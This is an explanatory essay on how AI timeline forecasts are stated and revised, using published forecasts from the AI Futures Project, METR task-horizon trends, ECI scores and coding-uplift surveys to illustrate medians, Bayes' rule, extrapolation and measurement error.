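# Revising a technology timeline as trend evidence comes in

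## What a timeline forecast says and what can change it

A technology timeline is a forecast of when a technology will reach a defined milestone. Careful forecasters state it as a probability distribution over dates. They give the chance that the milestone will be reached by, say, 2030 and the larger chance that it will be reached by 2050, and leave the remaining probability for later dates or never. They revise the distribution as measurements of the technology accumulate. These revisions are unusually well documented for advanced AI, because since 2020 several forecasters have published dates, changed them publicly and explained why.

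One such group is the AI Futures Project, whose executive director is Daniel Kokotajlo. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave each author's forecast of when an Automated Coder (AC) will arrive. An AC is an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

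| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

F(t) is the probability that the milestone has arrived by date t. The 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile are the dates at which F reaches 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90. The forecast horizon is the time from today to the median date. Kokotajlo's was fifteen months in August 2026.

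### Median, mode and tails

People who quote a timeline usually quote its median. This is practical because a median can exist even when the forecaster leaves some probability for "never", which would make the average arrival date infinite. But the median doesn't show how widely the forecast is spread. Kokotajlo and Halstead give the same month for their 10th percentiles, while their medians are fourteen months apart and their 90th percentiles are nearly twenty years apart. Lifland gives AC a 50% chance of arriving by January 2030 and a 10% chance of taking more than 44 years.

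Much of the gap between the three comes from how much weight each gives to the chance that progress stalls or that the group's model is wrong. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland sets his dates later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Halstead makes a similar allowance and mentions that problems with reliability and alignment (getting an AI to do what its developers intend) could make otherwise capable systems less useful. Three methods of estimating the AC date gave Kokotajlo similar answers, so he instead made his distribution slightly narrower than the model's, which can be done without moving the median.

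A forecast's mode is its single most likely date, which can differ from its median, and confusing the two has caused trouble. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In November 2025, they added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

Timeline forecasts tend to have a long right tail because a milestone that hasn't happened yet can't arrive before today but could be delayed indefinitely. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 gives 5% to the rest of that year, 22% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 11% to 2029, and spreads the remaining 47% thinly over the decades after. The mode, or most likely year, is 2027, but the forecaster thinks there is a 78% chance that the milestone won't arrive that year. The median is 2029. Comparing the mode of an old forecast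 with the median of a new one would therefore show a delay even if the forecaster had changed nothing.

### Probability at a fixed date

News reports usually describe a revised forecast by how far its median moved, saying that it "slips by two years" or "comes forward by eighteen months". But the same change in probability moves the median further when the distribution is flatter. If a forecaster puts 20 percentage points of probability on each year around a median of 2029, a five-point change moves the median by three months. If a forecaster puts two points on each year around a median of 2060, a five-point change moves the median by two and a half years, which makes the revision look ten times as large.

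Halstead's adjustments in August show the effect in a real forecast. The model gave him a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. His 90th percentile ended up at January 2050, probably a decade or more later than the model's, because the curve is nearly flat in the tail and a small drop in probability there delays the percentile by years.

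It is often better to pick a date and ask how the probability of arrival by that date has changed. Comparing probabilities also helps clarify disagreements between people. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would likely arrive in 2027. SAR is a later milestone than AC, the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi disagreed and put the probability of SAR in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under. A headline would give 2027 for one side and a later date for the other, even though their probabilities may differ by no more than ten or twenty percentage points.

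If a forecaster raises the probability that a technology will arrive by 2100 from 97% to 99%, readers learn little about what the forecaster now expects of the next five years. The useful dates are those by which the forecaster is quite unsure whether the technology will arrive.

### Why a forecast horizon shortens

A forecast horizon can shorten because time has passed, because new evidence has come in, because forecasters have changed the model or its inputs, or because they have changed the milestone or its conditions. Forecasters learn something new about the world only from the new evidence, and readers can't tell from the headline date which of these caused the change.

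Time is the simplest. Had Kokotajlo left his median date alone from August to November 2026, his horizon would have fallen from fifteen months to twelve without any change of opinion. There is a complication, though. If a date passes and the milestone has not arrived, the forecaster must remove the probability assigned to the elapsed period and scale up the rest. For a later date t and a present date s, the probability becomes

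(F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s)).

If January 2027 passes without AC, the 10% probability Kokotajlo assigned to that period is eliminated. His chance of AC by November 2027 drops from 50% to 0.40/0.90, about 44%, and his new median falls at the old 55th percentile, somewhat after November 2027. A correctly updated median therefore moves later as time passes without AC. Strictly speaking, non-arrival is evidence, but this shift requires no measurement.

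Most of the evidence that leads people to revise AI timelines is trend evidence, meaning repeated measurements of one quantity over time. The best-known series is the task time horizon, published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It measures the length of tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a four-hour horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours, however long the model itself needs. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the measure overstates what AI can do inside companies, because tasks that can be automatically graded as pass or fail are tidier than real work.

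The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks into a single score per model. The points have no natural meaning, so forecasters look at differences between scores and at the rate of growth. For its August model, the AI Futures Project put the current level at 161 points, rising by 15 a year.

Changes to a model or its inputs are harder to spot, because forecasters often make them in the same week as they take in new data. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's AC median moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. The update cites new evidence, including a revised METR series with a faster trend and new models that had kept up the fast growth seen since 2024. It also cites further analysis of existing data points. Finally, Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the 80% task time horizon required for AC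 from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

That last change has a considerable effect by itself. If the task time horizon doubles every four and a half months, as Lifland estimated at the time, a threshold one third as long arrives about seven months sooner. Kokotajlo based the cut on his impression of an actual model, so it wasn't arbitrary. But it was a judgement about where the threshold should be, and a reader who attributes the whole revision to faster measured progress will overstate what the measurements showed.

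Some revisions involve no new data. A commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gave early 2031 as a median for the full automation of AI research and development, then said this did not describe their views very well and moved to slightly longer timelines, mostly from "thinking more carefully". Such revisions are common and reasonable, because published forecasts rest on judgement as well as calculation. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the group's overall views as based only partly on its modelling, with some of the rest coming from intuition. Thinking more carefully can improve a forecast, but the resulting revision gives outsiders no evidence about whether the technology has sped up.

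Forecasters can isolate the effect of new evidence by keeping their model fixed. In one of their November analyses, Lifland and colleagues left their model and all its parameter ranges unchanged and discarded the simulated futures that didn't match a new METR estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI progress. Any difference between the forecasts before and after this filtering is due to the estimate. The group could then ask separately whether the model itself needed fixing.

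A timeline forecast also depends on the milestone it refers to. Zvi notes that people who discuss AI timelines may mean anything from the first system with some stated capability to the point at which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines the company's prediction of "powerful AI", and much of that task is defining the phrase so that events can prove the prediction true or false. Even when a group defines its terms, it can mislead a hurried reader by changing which milestone it leads with. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for SAR shortened considerably between August and November. In August, Kokotajlo gave SAR only an even chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median was around 2030, while the group's November headline for SAR was 2027. A reader who compared that headline with Kokotajlo's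 August median for AC, which was also in 2027, would see no change.

Conditions work the same way. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event if something else is true. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* contrasts asking who will win an election with asking how the chance of a stock market crash changes if a given party wins. The AI Futures Project admitted in August that it had not been clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and that some of its forecasters had assumed the dates did not. It settled on forecasts that assume no such slowdown, and the November update has a similar condition.

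Assuming that development runs at full speed can change a forecast considerably. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance by 2030 if development runs at full speed and a 20% chance if governments or companies restrain it, and thinks there is a 25% chance of restraint. The unconditional probability is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20, or 50%. If the forecaster announced next year that the forecast now assumes full speed, the published figure would rise from 50% to 60%, even if the forecaster had learned nothing about the technology or about governments.

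### Bayes' rule and calibration

When evidence does arrive, probability theory has a rule for how far it should move a forecast. Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a forecaster gives AC a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, which is odds of 2 to 3. A new model then scores well above the trend, and the forecaster judges such a score twice as probable in a world where AC arrives by that date as in one where it does not. Multiplying the odds by 2 gives 4 to 3, a probability of 57%. If the score were equally probable in both worlds, the ratio would be 1 and the forecast should not change, however impressive the score.

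The same observation changes a forecast by a different amount if the starting probability is different. For someone who starts at 5%, a likelihood ratio of 2 raises the odds from 1 to 19 to 2 to 19, which raises the probability to only about 10%. Two people can therefore agree on how strong the evidence is, yet one revises by seventeen points and the other by five.

The ratio also has to describe what the forecaster saw. The most influential evidence behind the November revision was a METR report, which concluded that AI development at Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had redacted the most important data. Most readers therefore have only the report as evidence, and they have to ask how probable such a report would be if the true acceleration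 were smaller.

Bayes' rule keeps a forecaster's probabilities consistent with one another, but how good they are depends partly on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. A single timeline therefore can't show whether its author is well calibrated. Kokotajlo's 10% chance of AC by January 2027 is compatible with either outcome, since events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. Judging calibration takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and milestones of this kind supply few. Conditional forecasts supply even fewer, because a forecast that assumes no slowdown can't be scored if a slowdown comes. Prediction markets on conditional questions have the same problem, and must refund all bets when the condition fails.

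## Turning a trend into a date

To get a date from a trend, a forecaster needs the quantity's present level, its growth rate, and the threshold level that corresponds to the milestone. If growth is exponential, the forecaster can express the growth rate as a doubling time. The time remaining is then the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between the present level and the threshold.

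In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published a calculation of this kind that anyone can check by hand. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they track uplift minus one, the part that AI adds, and assume that it grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when an Automated Coder (AC) arrives. If U is the present uplift, A the uplift at AC and d the doubling time, the time remaining is

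d × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1)).

Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes about 21 months, and 21 months from August 2026 is May 2028.

If uplift itself, rather than uplift minus one, doubled every five months, it would go from 2 to 20 in under 17 months, and AC would arrive around the start of 2028. But the same trend extended backwards would put uplift at 1 in March 2026 and below 1 before that, which would mean AI had been slowing engineers down until then.

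Kokotajlo took his doubling time partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of their own coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus one rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's new model at the time, was ahead of the company's long-run trend, and correcting for this lengthened the doubling time to about three and a half months. Kokotajlo settled on five months because other researchers he respects, including Lifland, thought growth was slower.

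### Which input moves the date most

The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at Kokotajlo's values.

| Input changed | Doublings needed | Months | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 7 months | 4.25 | 30 | February 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 2.66 | 13 | September 2027 |
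| Present uplift of 1.2 | 6.57 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift of 32 at AC | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift of 40 at AC | 5.29 | 26 | October 2028 |

The date depends least on the threshold. The full AI Futures Model has a median uplift of 32 at Automated Coder (AC), and using that figure instead of 20 delays the date by less than four months. The date depends on the logarithm of the threshold, so doubling the threshold delays it by only about one doubling time. People who disagree a good deal about how capable an AC must be can therefore still predict similar arrival dates.

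For a given percentage error, the doubling time matters most. Making it 10% longer makes the whole wait 10% longer, about two months, while a 10% higher threshold adds only three weeks. But present uplift can move the date further because it has the widest range of plausible values. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to be useful to them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff survey of April 2026 gave 4. Changing the uplift from 1.04 to 4 would move AC from spring 2030 to September 2027, more than two and a half years earlier.

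Staff surveys are better evidence for the growth rate of uplift than for its level. If engineers always overstate uplift minus one by a factor of three, a reported uplift of 4 is really 2, and a forecast that uses the 4 gives a date eight months too early. The doubling time is still right unless the exaggeration is growing, because the same factor inflates the earlier and later answers.

Later reports have widened the range further. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes METR's investigation of the company that autumn, in which staff using its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If 12 were the true coding uplift, AC would be less than one doubling away, or about four months at Kokotajlo's rate. But the figure shouldn't go straight into the formula, because it comes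 from informal polls and interviews and covers whatever work the respondents do, not just coding. METR itself, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, called such self-reports hard to interpret.

Errors can also compound. Using the same model and threshold, a forecaster who takes both the uplift of 4 and the doubling time of three and a half months from Anthropic's surveys gets May 2027, while one who prefers an uplift of 1.2 and a doubling time of seven months gets June 2030.

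The same calculation works for METR's task time horizon, but the threshold is much further away. Suppose the best model has a task time horizon of four hours at 80% success and AC requires a working year, about 2,000 hours. That is a 500-fold increase, or about nine doublings, which take 36 months at four months each. If growth is instead faster than exponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, the nine doublings take about 24 months, and any threshold, however high, is reached within 40 months. The same assumption shortens the uplift forecast only from 21 months to 18, because that forecast involves fewer doublings. A forecaster who extrapolates task time horizons therefore has to judge whether growth will be faster than exponential, and the data so far can't settle that.

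### The fitting window

METR's series shows how much the doubling time depends on the years a forecaster includes. Version 1.1 of its task time horizons, published in January 2026, uses 228 tasks instead of 170 and gives doubling times in days for several starting years (METR, 2026).

| Models released since | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 | 196.5 |
| 2023 | 165.3 | 130.8 |
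| 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

The figure of 196.5 days uses the old estimates for models from before 2023, which METR did not test again.

On the new tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a task time horizon of 320 minutes at 50% success. Five doublings would raise that to about 170 hours, roughly a working month. Growth that large would take 2.7 years at the rate since 2019, 1.8 years at the rate since 2023 and 1.2 years at the rate since 2024. The projected date therefore moves by up to eighteen months depending on the starting year.

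A short window picks up a recent change in growth, but it contains fewer models, so one unusual release can distort the trend more easily. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum post written after METR's January release, estimated current growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It still predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. The reasoning was presumably that spending on one kind of training can grow faster than the total budget only while it is a small part of that budget.

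The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also began rising faster in 2024. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) describes roughly constant growth from 2022 to 2024, then growth two to three times as fast since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) arrived. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that growth increased by about 90% in April 2024. Wiblin acknowledges that other ways of dividing the data show a smaller acceleration.

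The faster pace has continued. A report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives Epoch's estimate as 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Fitting the new rate is a separate problem from judging how soon a forecaster should have accepted it as lasting.

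### How error grows with distance

Even a well-fitted trend becomes less reliable the further ahead a forecaster extends it. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, give a formula for how much less. They assume that the logarithm of the quantity changes each period by a fixed average step plus a random shock with variance K². The shocks are permanent, so a bad year isn't made up later. A forecaster estimates the average step from m past periods and extends it τ periods into the future. The variance of the forecast error is then

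K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ term comes from future shocks, which add up one period at a time. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated growth rate. That error has variance K²/m, and the forecast repeats it in every period, so its contribution to the forecast variance grows with the square of the distance. Once the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back, the error in the growth rate adds more variance than the future shocks do.

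METR's series since 2019 covers about seven years, and its series since 2024 covers about two. For a forecast three years ahead, the term in brackets is 3 + 9/7, or 4.3, with seven years of data and 3 + 9/2, or 7.5, with two. The typical error is proportional to the square root of this term, so it is about a third larger with the short window. If a typical yearly shock is half a doubling, the typical error is 1.0 doublings with seven years of data and 1.4 with two.

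This seems to favour the long window, but the formula assumes that the underlying growth rate never changed. If growth did speed up in 2024, the long window gives a precise estimate of a rate that no longer applies. Three years of growth at the rate since 2019 is 5.6 doublings, compared with 12.4 at the rate since 2024. That difference of nearly seven doublings is far larger than the extra 0.4 doublings of random error from using fewer years.

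The uplift trend is a less reliable basis for a date than either METR series. Anthropic's two surveys give only one seven-month step, and Kokotajlo's estimates put AC three such steps away. With m = 1 and τ = 3, the growth-rate term is 9 and the shock term is 3, so most of the expected error comes from not knowing the growth rate. Kokotajlo was probably right not to use the surveys' doubling time unadjusted.

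### Equal steps on a log scale

Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reviewed his own forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that many had been too slow and gave two main reasons. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend held. He also misjudged what steady exponential growth looks like in a benchmark score. On an exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings, but he had treated it as similar to a rise from 10% to 12%.

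Low scores look like failure, so a forecaster can easily miss that they are doubling. Suppose a model scores 2% on a hard test and its successor scores 4% a year later. Someone who projects a gain of two percentage points a year expects 10% after another three years, while someone who projects a doubling every year expects 32%. After one more year the two forecasts are still close, at 6% and 8%, so the first forecaster gets little warning of the error.

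Scores can't double forever, since they stop at 100%. A common remedy is to extrapolate the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At low scores, doubling the odds almost doubles the score. At higher scores the gains shrink. Doubling the odds repeatedly takes a score from 32% to 48%, then 65%, then 79%, while doubling the score would give 64% and then an impossible 128%. If the odds keep doubling at a steady rate, the score follows an S-curve over time that is steepest around 50%. A benchmark score can therefore seem stuck for years, pass through the middle of its range in a few releases, and then seem to stall again, while the underlying ability improves at a constant rate.

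### When old measurements change

Past data can be revised, although forecasters usually treat only the future as uncertain. In its January release, METR revised its estimates for existing models using new tasks. The estimate for the original GPT-4 fell by 35%, from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the estimate for a later version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214.

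METR's estimate of how much the task time horizon grew between GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, rose when METR changed its test tasks. The horizon grew 26-fold on the old tasks, doubling about every six months, and 61-fold on the new ones, doubling about every five. METR attributes most of the changes to the new task suite and random variation between runs, with a small contribution from new testing software. It thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the new series measures a slightly different quantity. The new estimates mostly fall within the old margins of error. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and a forecaster who shortened a timeline for that reason was responding mainly to the change of test.

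In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Berkeley statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian found a deeper problem with comparing old and new points. METR's method assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount with each doubling of the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely rose between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

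The GPT-4 models were in the flat stretch, where a small change in success rates changes the task time horizon a lot. This may partly explain why their estimates shifted so much in January. For the same reason, some of the rapid growth of 2024, when the best models went from a few minutes to more than half an hour, may have been unusually easy to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the overall exponential trend, and growth above thirty minutes has been fast too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a task time horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, a doubling every 113 days. That is only two models, but it suggests a current pace somewhat slower than the 89-day figure and far faster than the 196-day one.

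The human times are uncertain as well. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its new suite that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could shift the task time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every model's time horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate, but it does change the distance to the threshold. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would move the date by about five months at a doubling time of four months.

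ErnestScribbler names one possible bias in METR's growth estimate that the public data can't rule out. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, who finish faster than typical ones, the recorded lengths of those tasks would be too short. Recent models would then look less capable than they are, and true growth would be faster than METR's estimate.

### Reaching the top of the test

METR can locate a model's 50% point only if the model fails a good share of the tasks. When it solves nearly all of them, the results give a lower bound on its ability but little information about how much more it could do. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes such a case, Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR estimated 12 hours, twice the previous leader's figure, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR warned readers, "When we say the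 measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The top of the interval is 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings. At four months per doubling, a forecaster using the estimate would have 15 months of uncertainty about where AI already stood, before making any assumption about the future.

By July 2026, Wiblin reports, the best models had effectively reached the top of METR's scale. The same thing happened on a different set of tasks, which models have to solve without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* can only place the 50% time horizon of Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026, between eight minutes and an hour, because Astra had nearly exhausted the tasks. The researchers' earlier median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that models could pass seven minutes by 2028. Even the bottom of the new range is above that, so they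 knew the forecast had been too slow, but not by how much.

METR extended its scale on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Astra can finish tasks about a working week long and that task lengths are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

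If those second-hand figures are right, they allow a rough test of the fitting windows. Claude Opus 4.5 and Astra were released about nine months apart. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes gives about 14 hours for Astra at the growth rate since 2019, about 24 hours at the rate since 2023, and about 49 hours at the rate since 2024. The shorter windows came closer to the 40 hours in a working week, but the comparison can't be exact because METR changed its tasks again between the two releases.

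While METR's scale could not measure the strongest models, some forecasters estimated task time horizons from ECI scores. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* describes their rule of thumb, which was that five ECI points went with a doubling of the 80% task time horizon among the models METR had tested. At 14 or 15 points a year, that gives about three doublings a year. Todd applied the same idea to Anthropic's internal version of the index and estimated that the most powerful available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The rule comes from models METR could measure, so using it for stronger ones means extrapolating the relationship between ECI scores and time horizons as well as the trend.

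### Benchmarks and real research work

Naam thinks all such estimates are misleading about AI research, the work that matters most for these forecasts. His evidence is data from inside AI companies. In September 2026, OpenAI published figures on how often its agents succeed at researchers' tasks of different lengths, which it updated in November. Google DeepMind released a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model. From these, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on the ECI rule are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

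METR's own work supports him on the difference between benchmarks and real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists some of the ways METR says its tasks differ from real ones. A program can score them automatically, they involve no other agents, they rarely require careful use of limited resources, and few of them punish mistakes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. The November update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

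How much this should delay a forecast depends on whether the gap is stable. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. Part of the gap exists because METR times engineers who are new to the code, while a company's own staff know it well and, as Wiblin points out, might need only a tenth of the time. Naam mentions the same tenfold difference. Without that difference, the gap is three- or fourfold, which is seven or eight months. A forecaster who already knew that benchmark tasks were easier may also have allowed for this by setting a higher threshold. Requiring a task time horizon of a working year for AC, as Kokotajlo did, makes little sense unless the benchmark overstates the models' abilities. Adding another 20 months to such a forecast would count the same problem twice.

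Naam acknowledges that exponential growth closes even a hundredfold gap in about seven doublings. His more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because the length of OpenAI's real tasks at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies. If he is right, the forecaster has the wrong growth rate, and the formula at the start of this section is most sensitive to that rate.

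OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. METR usually fits an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of task length. Fitted to these two categories, the curve gives a 50% task length of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months, which is not much slower than on METR's benchmark. But the same curves, extended to 80% success, give 13 minutes in March and only 16 in October. On this rough reading, agents got much better at long tasks they used to fail and only slightly more reliable at short ones.

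Two categories are little data for fitting a curve, and the 80% figures lie well outside them. Those figures are also affected by a weakness in the method that METR (2026) describes in a note on the limits of its measure. One curve has to fit both ends of the data, so when a model improves on long tasks the curve flattens, and the 80% estimate can fall even if the model has got no worse at short tasks. For the same reason, the similar 50% and 80% trends on METR's own benchmark confirm each other less than they seem to.

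The success rate that matters depends on the milestone. An agent that succeeds half the time can speed up an engineer who checks its work, so slow growth at 80% success need not hold back coding uplift much. That slow growth is a bigger obstacle to AC, which has to be able to stand in for a company's engineers. Retrying doesn't solve the problem. Wiblin cites METR's rule of thumb that, among tasks with an average success rate of 50%, a model always completes about a third, sometimes completes a third and never completes the rest.

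The best reply to Naam is that the tasks in the company data keep changing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that researchers have been giving agents more complex and longer-running work. According to iXBT, OpenAI warns that staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. If people hand over harder three-hour tasks every time a new model arrives, the success rate on three-hour tasks will understate the improvement. The success rate could also overstate it, because researchers learn which jobs agents do well and may delegate more of them. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involve writing code to run finished models, so a shift towards monitoring would raise the average even if the agents had not improved.

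A company could find out which effect is larger by saving a sample of its researchers' March requests and running October's agents on them. Until one does, Naam's data are a good reason to widen a forecast based on benchmarks and to put more probability on later dates, but a weaker reason to replace the benchmark's growth rate with the slow one he finds at 80% success.

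## How far one new result should move the forecast

A new record is evidence for an earlier date only if it is higher than the forecaster expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote a 2020 report on AI timelines, published her predictions for the end of the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was then 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so she predicted 169. A model that scored 169 in December would be far better than any model from January, but it would give Cotra no reason to move her dates, because she already expected that much progress.

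Results on trend still have some value. They make a forecaster more confident in the trend, which narrows the range of likely dates. They are also evidence against a slowdown, so the same score can shorten the timeline of someone who predicted one without shifting the timeline of someone who expected the trend to hold.

A surprise can also come from a mistake about the starting point. In December 2024, Cotra predicted that the leading AI companies' annualised revenue would grow from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion in a year. It reached $30.5 billion. But a friend who looked into the figures told her that the starting value was probably nearer $6.4 billion. At the growth rate she predicted, revenue would then have reached about $24 billion, so roughly half of her surprise came from the wrong starting value.

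### Sorting a year of AI news

Wiblin applied this test to the first half of 2026 in the review he recorded on 3 July. He compared each development with what he had expected, and warned that people who had expected something else should draw different conclusions. METR's task time horizon had doubled about every four months, as he had expected, so it did not change his view.

Five developments made him expect AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can) sooner. Useful AI agents had arrived about a year earlier than he might have guessed. AI companies' revenue had grown faster than almost anyone anticipated, and Anthropic had reported that AI was significantly speeding up its research. Anthropic's Mythos model was about three months ahead of schedule. The fifth corrected his earlier view. In January he had argued that more than half of the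 progress in 2025 might have come from letting models use more computing power on each question, which could eventually make them more expensive than people. Redwood Research then found that the cost of using AI to complete METR's tasks had stayed at about 3% of the cost of paying a person, even as the tasks got longer.

Mythos could have moved Wiblin's forecast much further. On Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, it represented six months of progress in three, and if that pace had continued, AGI would have arrived twice as fast. But progress returned to its old rate over the next two months. Wiblin thinks Anthropic had probably trained an unusually large model earlier than past trends would have predicted, so he counted a gain of three months and left his estimate of the growth rate unchanged. He admits that two data points aren't enough to be sure.

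Wiblin left his timeline unchanged after OpenAI announced in May that a model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. He already expected AI to become superhuman at mathematics, and the model had worked methodically through the possible approaches. A sudden flash of insight would have impressed him more, because developers don't directly train models to have one. In terms of likelihood ratios, a methodical proof is quite probable whether or not AGI is near, while a flash of insight would be much more probable if models were developing a deeper understanding.

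Wiblin's one reason for expecting AGI later was AI's poor performance at messy, real-world work. An AI put in charge of a café in Stockholm hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. These results are evidence for a later date only if Wiblin had expected better ones, and he doesn't say what he had expected. He also thinks AI is improving at such work. It would be more useful to know whether it is improving faster or slower than at tidy tasks, but he knows of no test that can measure that.

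Taking everything together, Wiblin moved his AGI date about one year earlier. In January he would have been shocked to see fully automated AI research in 2027 but could imagine it in 2028. By July those years had become 2026 and 2027. Because six months had also passed, the time he expected to remain before AGI had shortened by about a year and a half.

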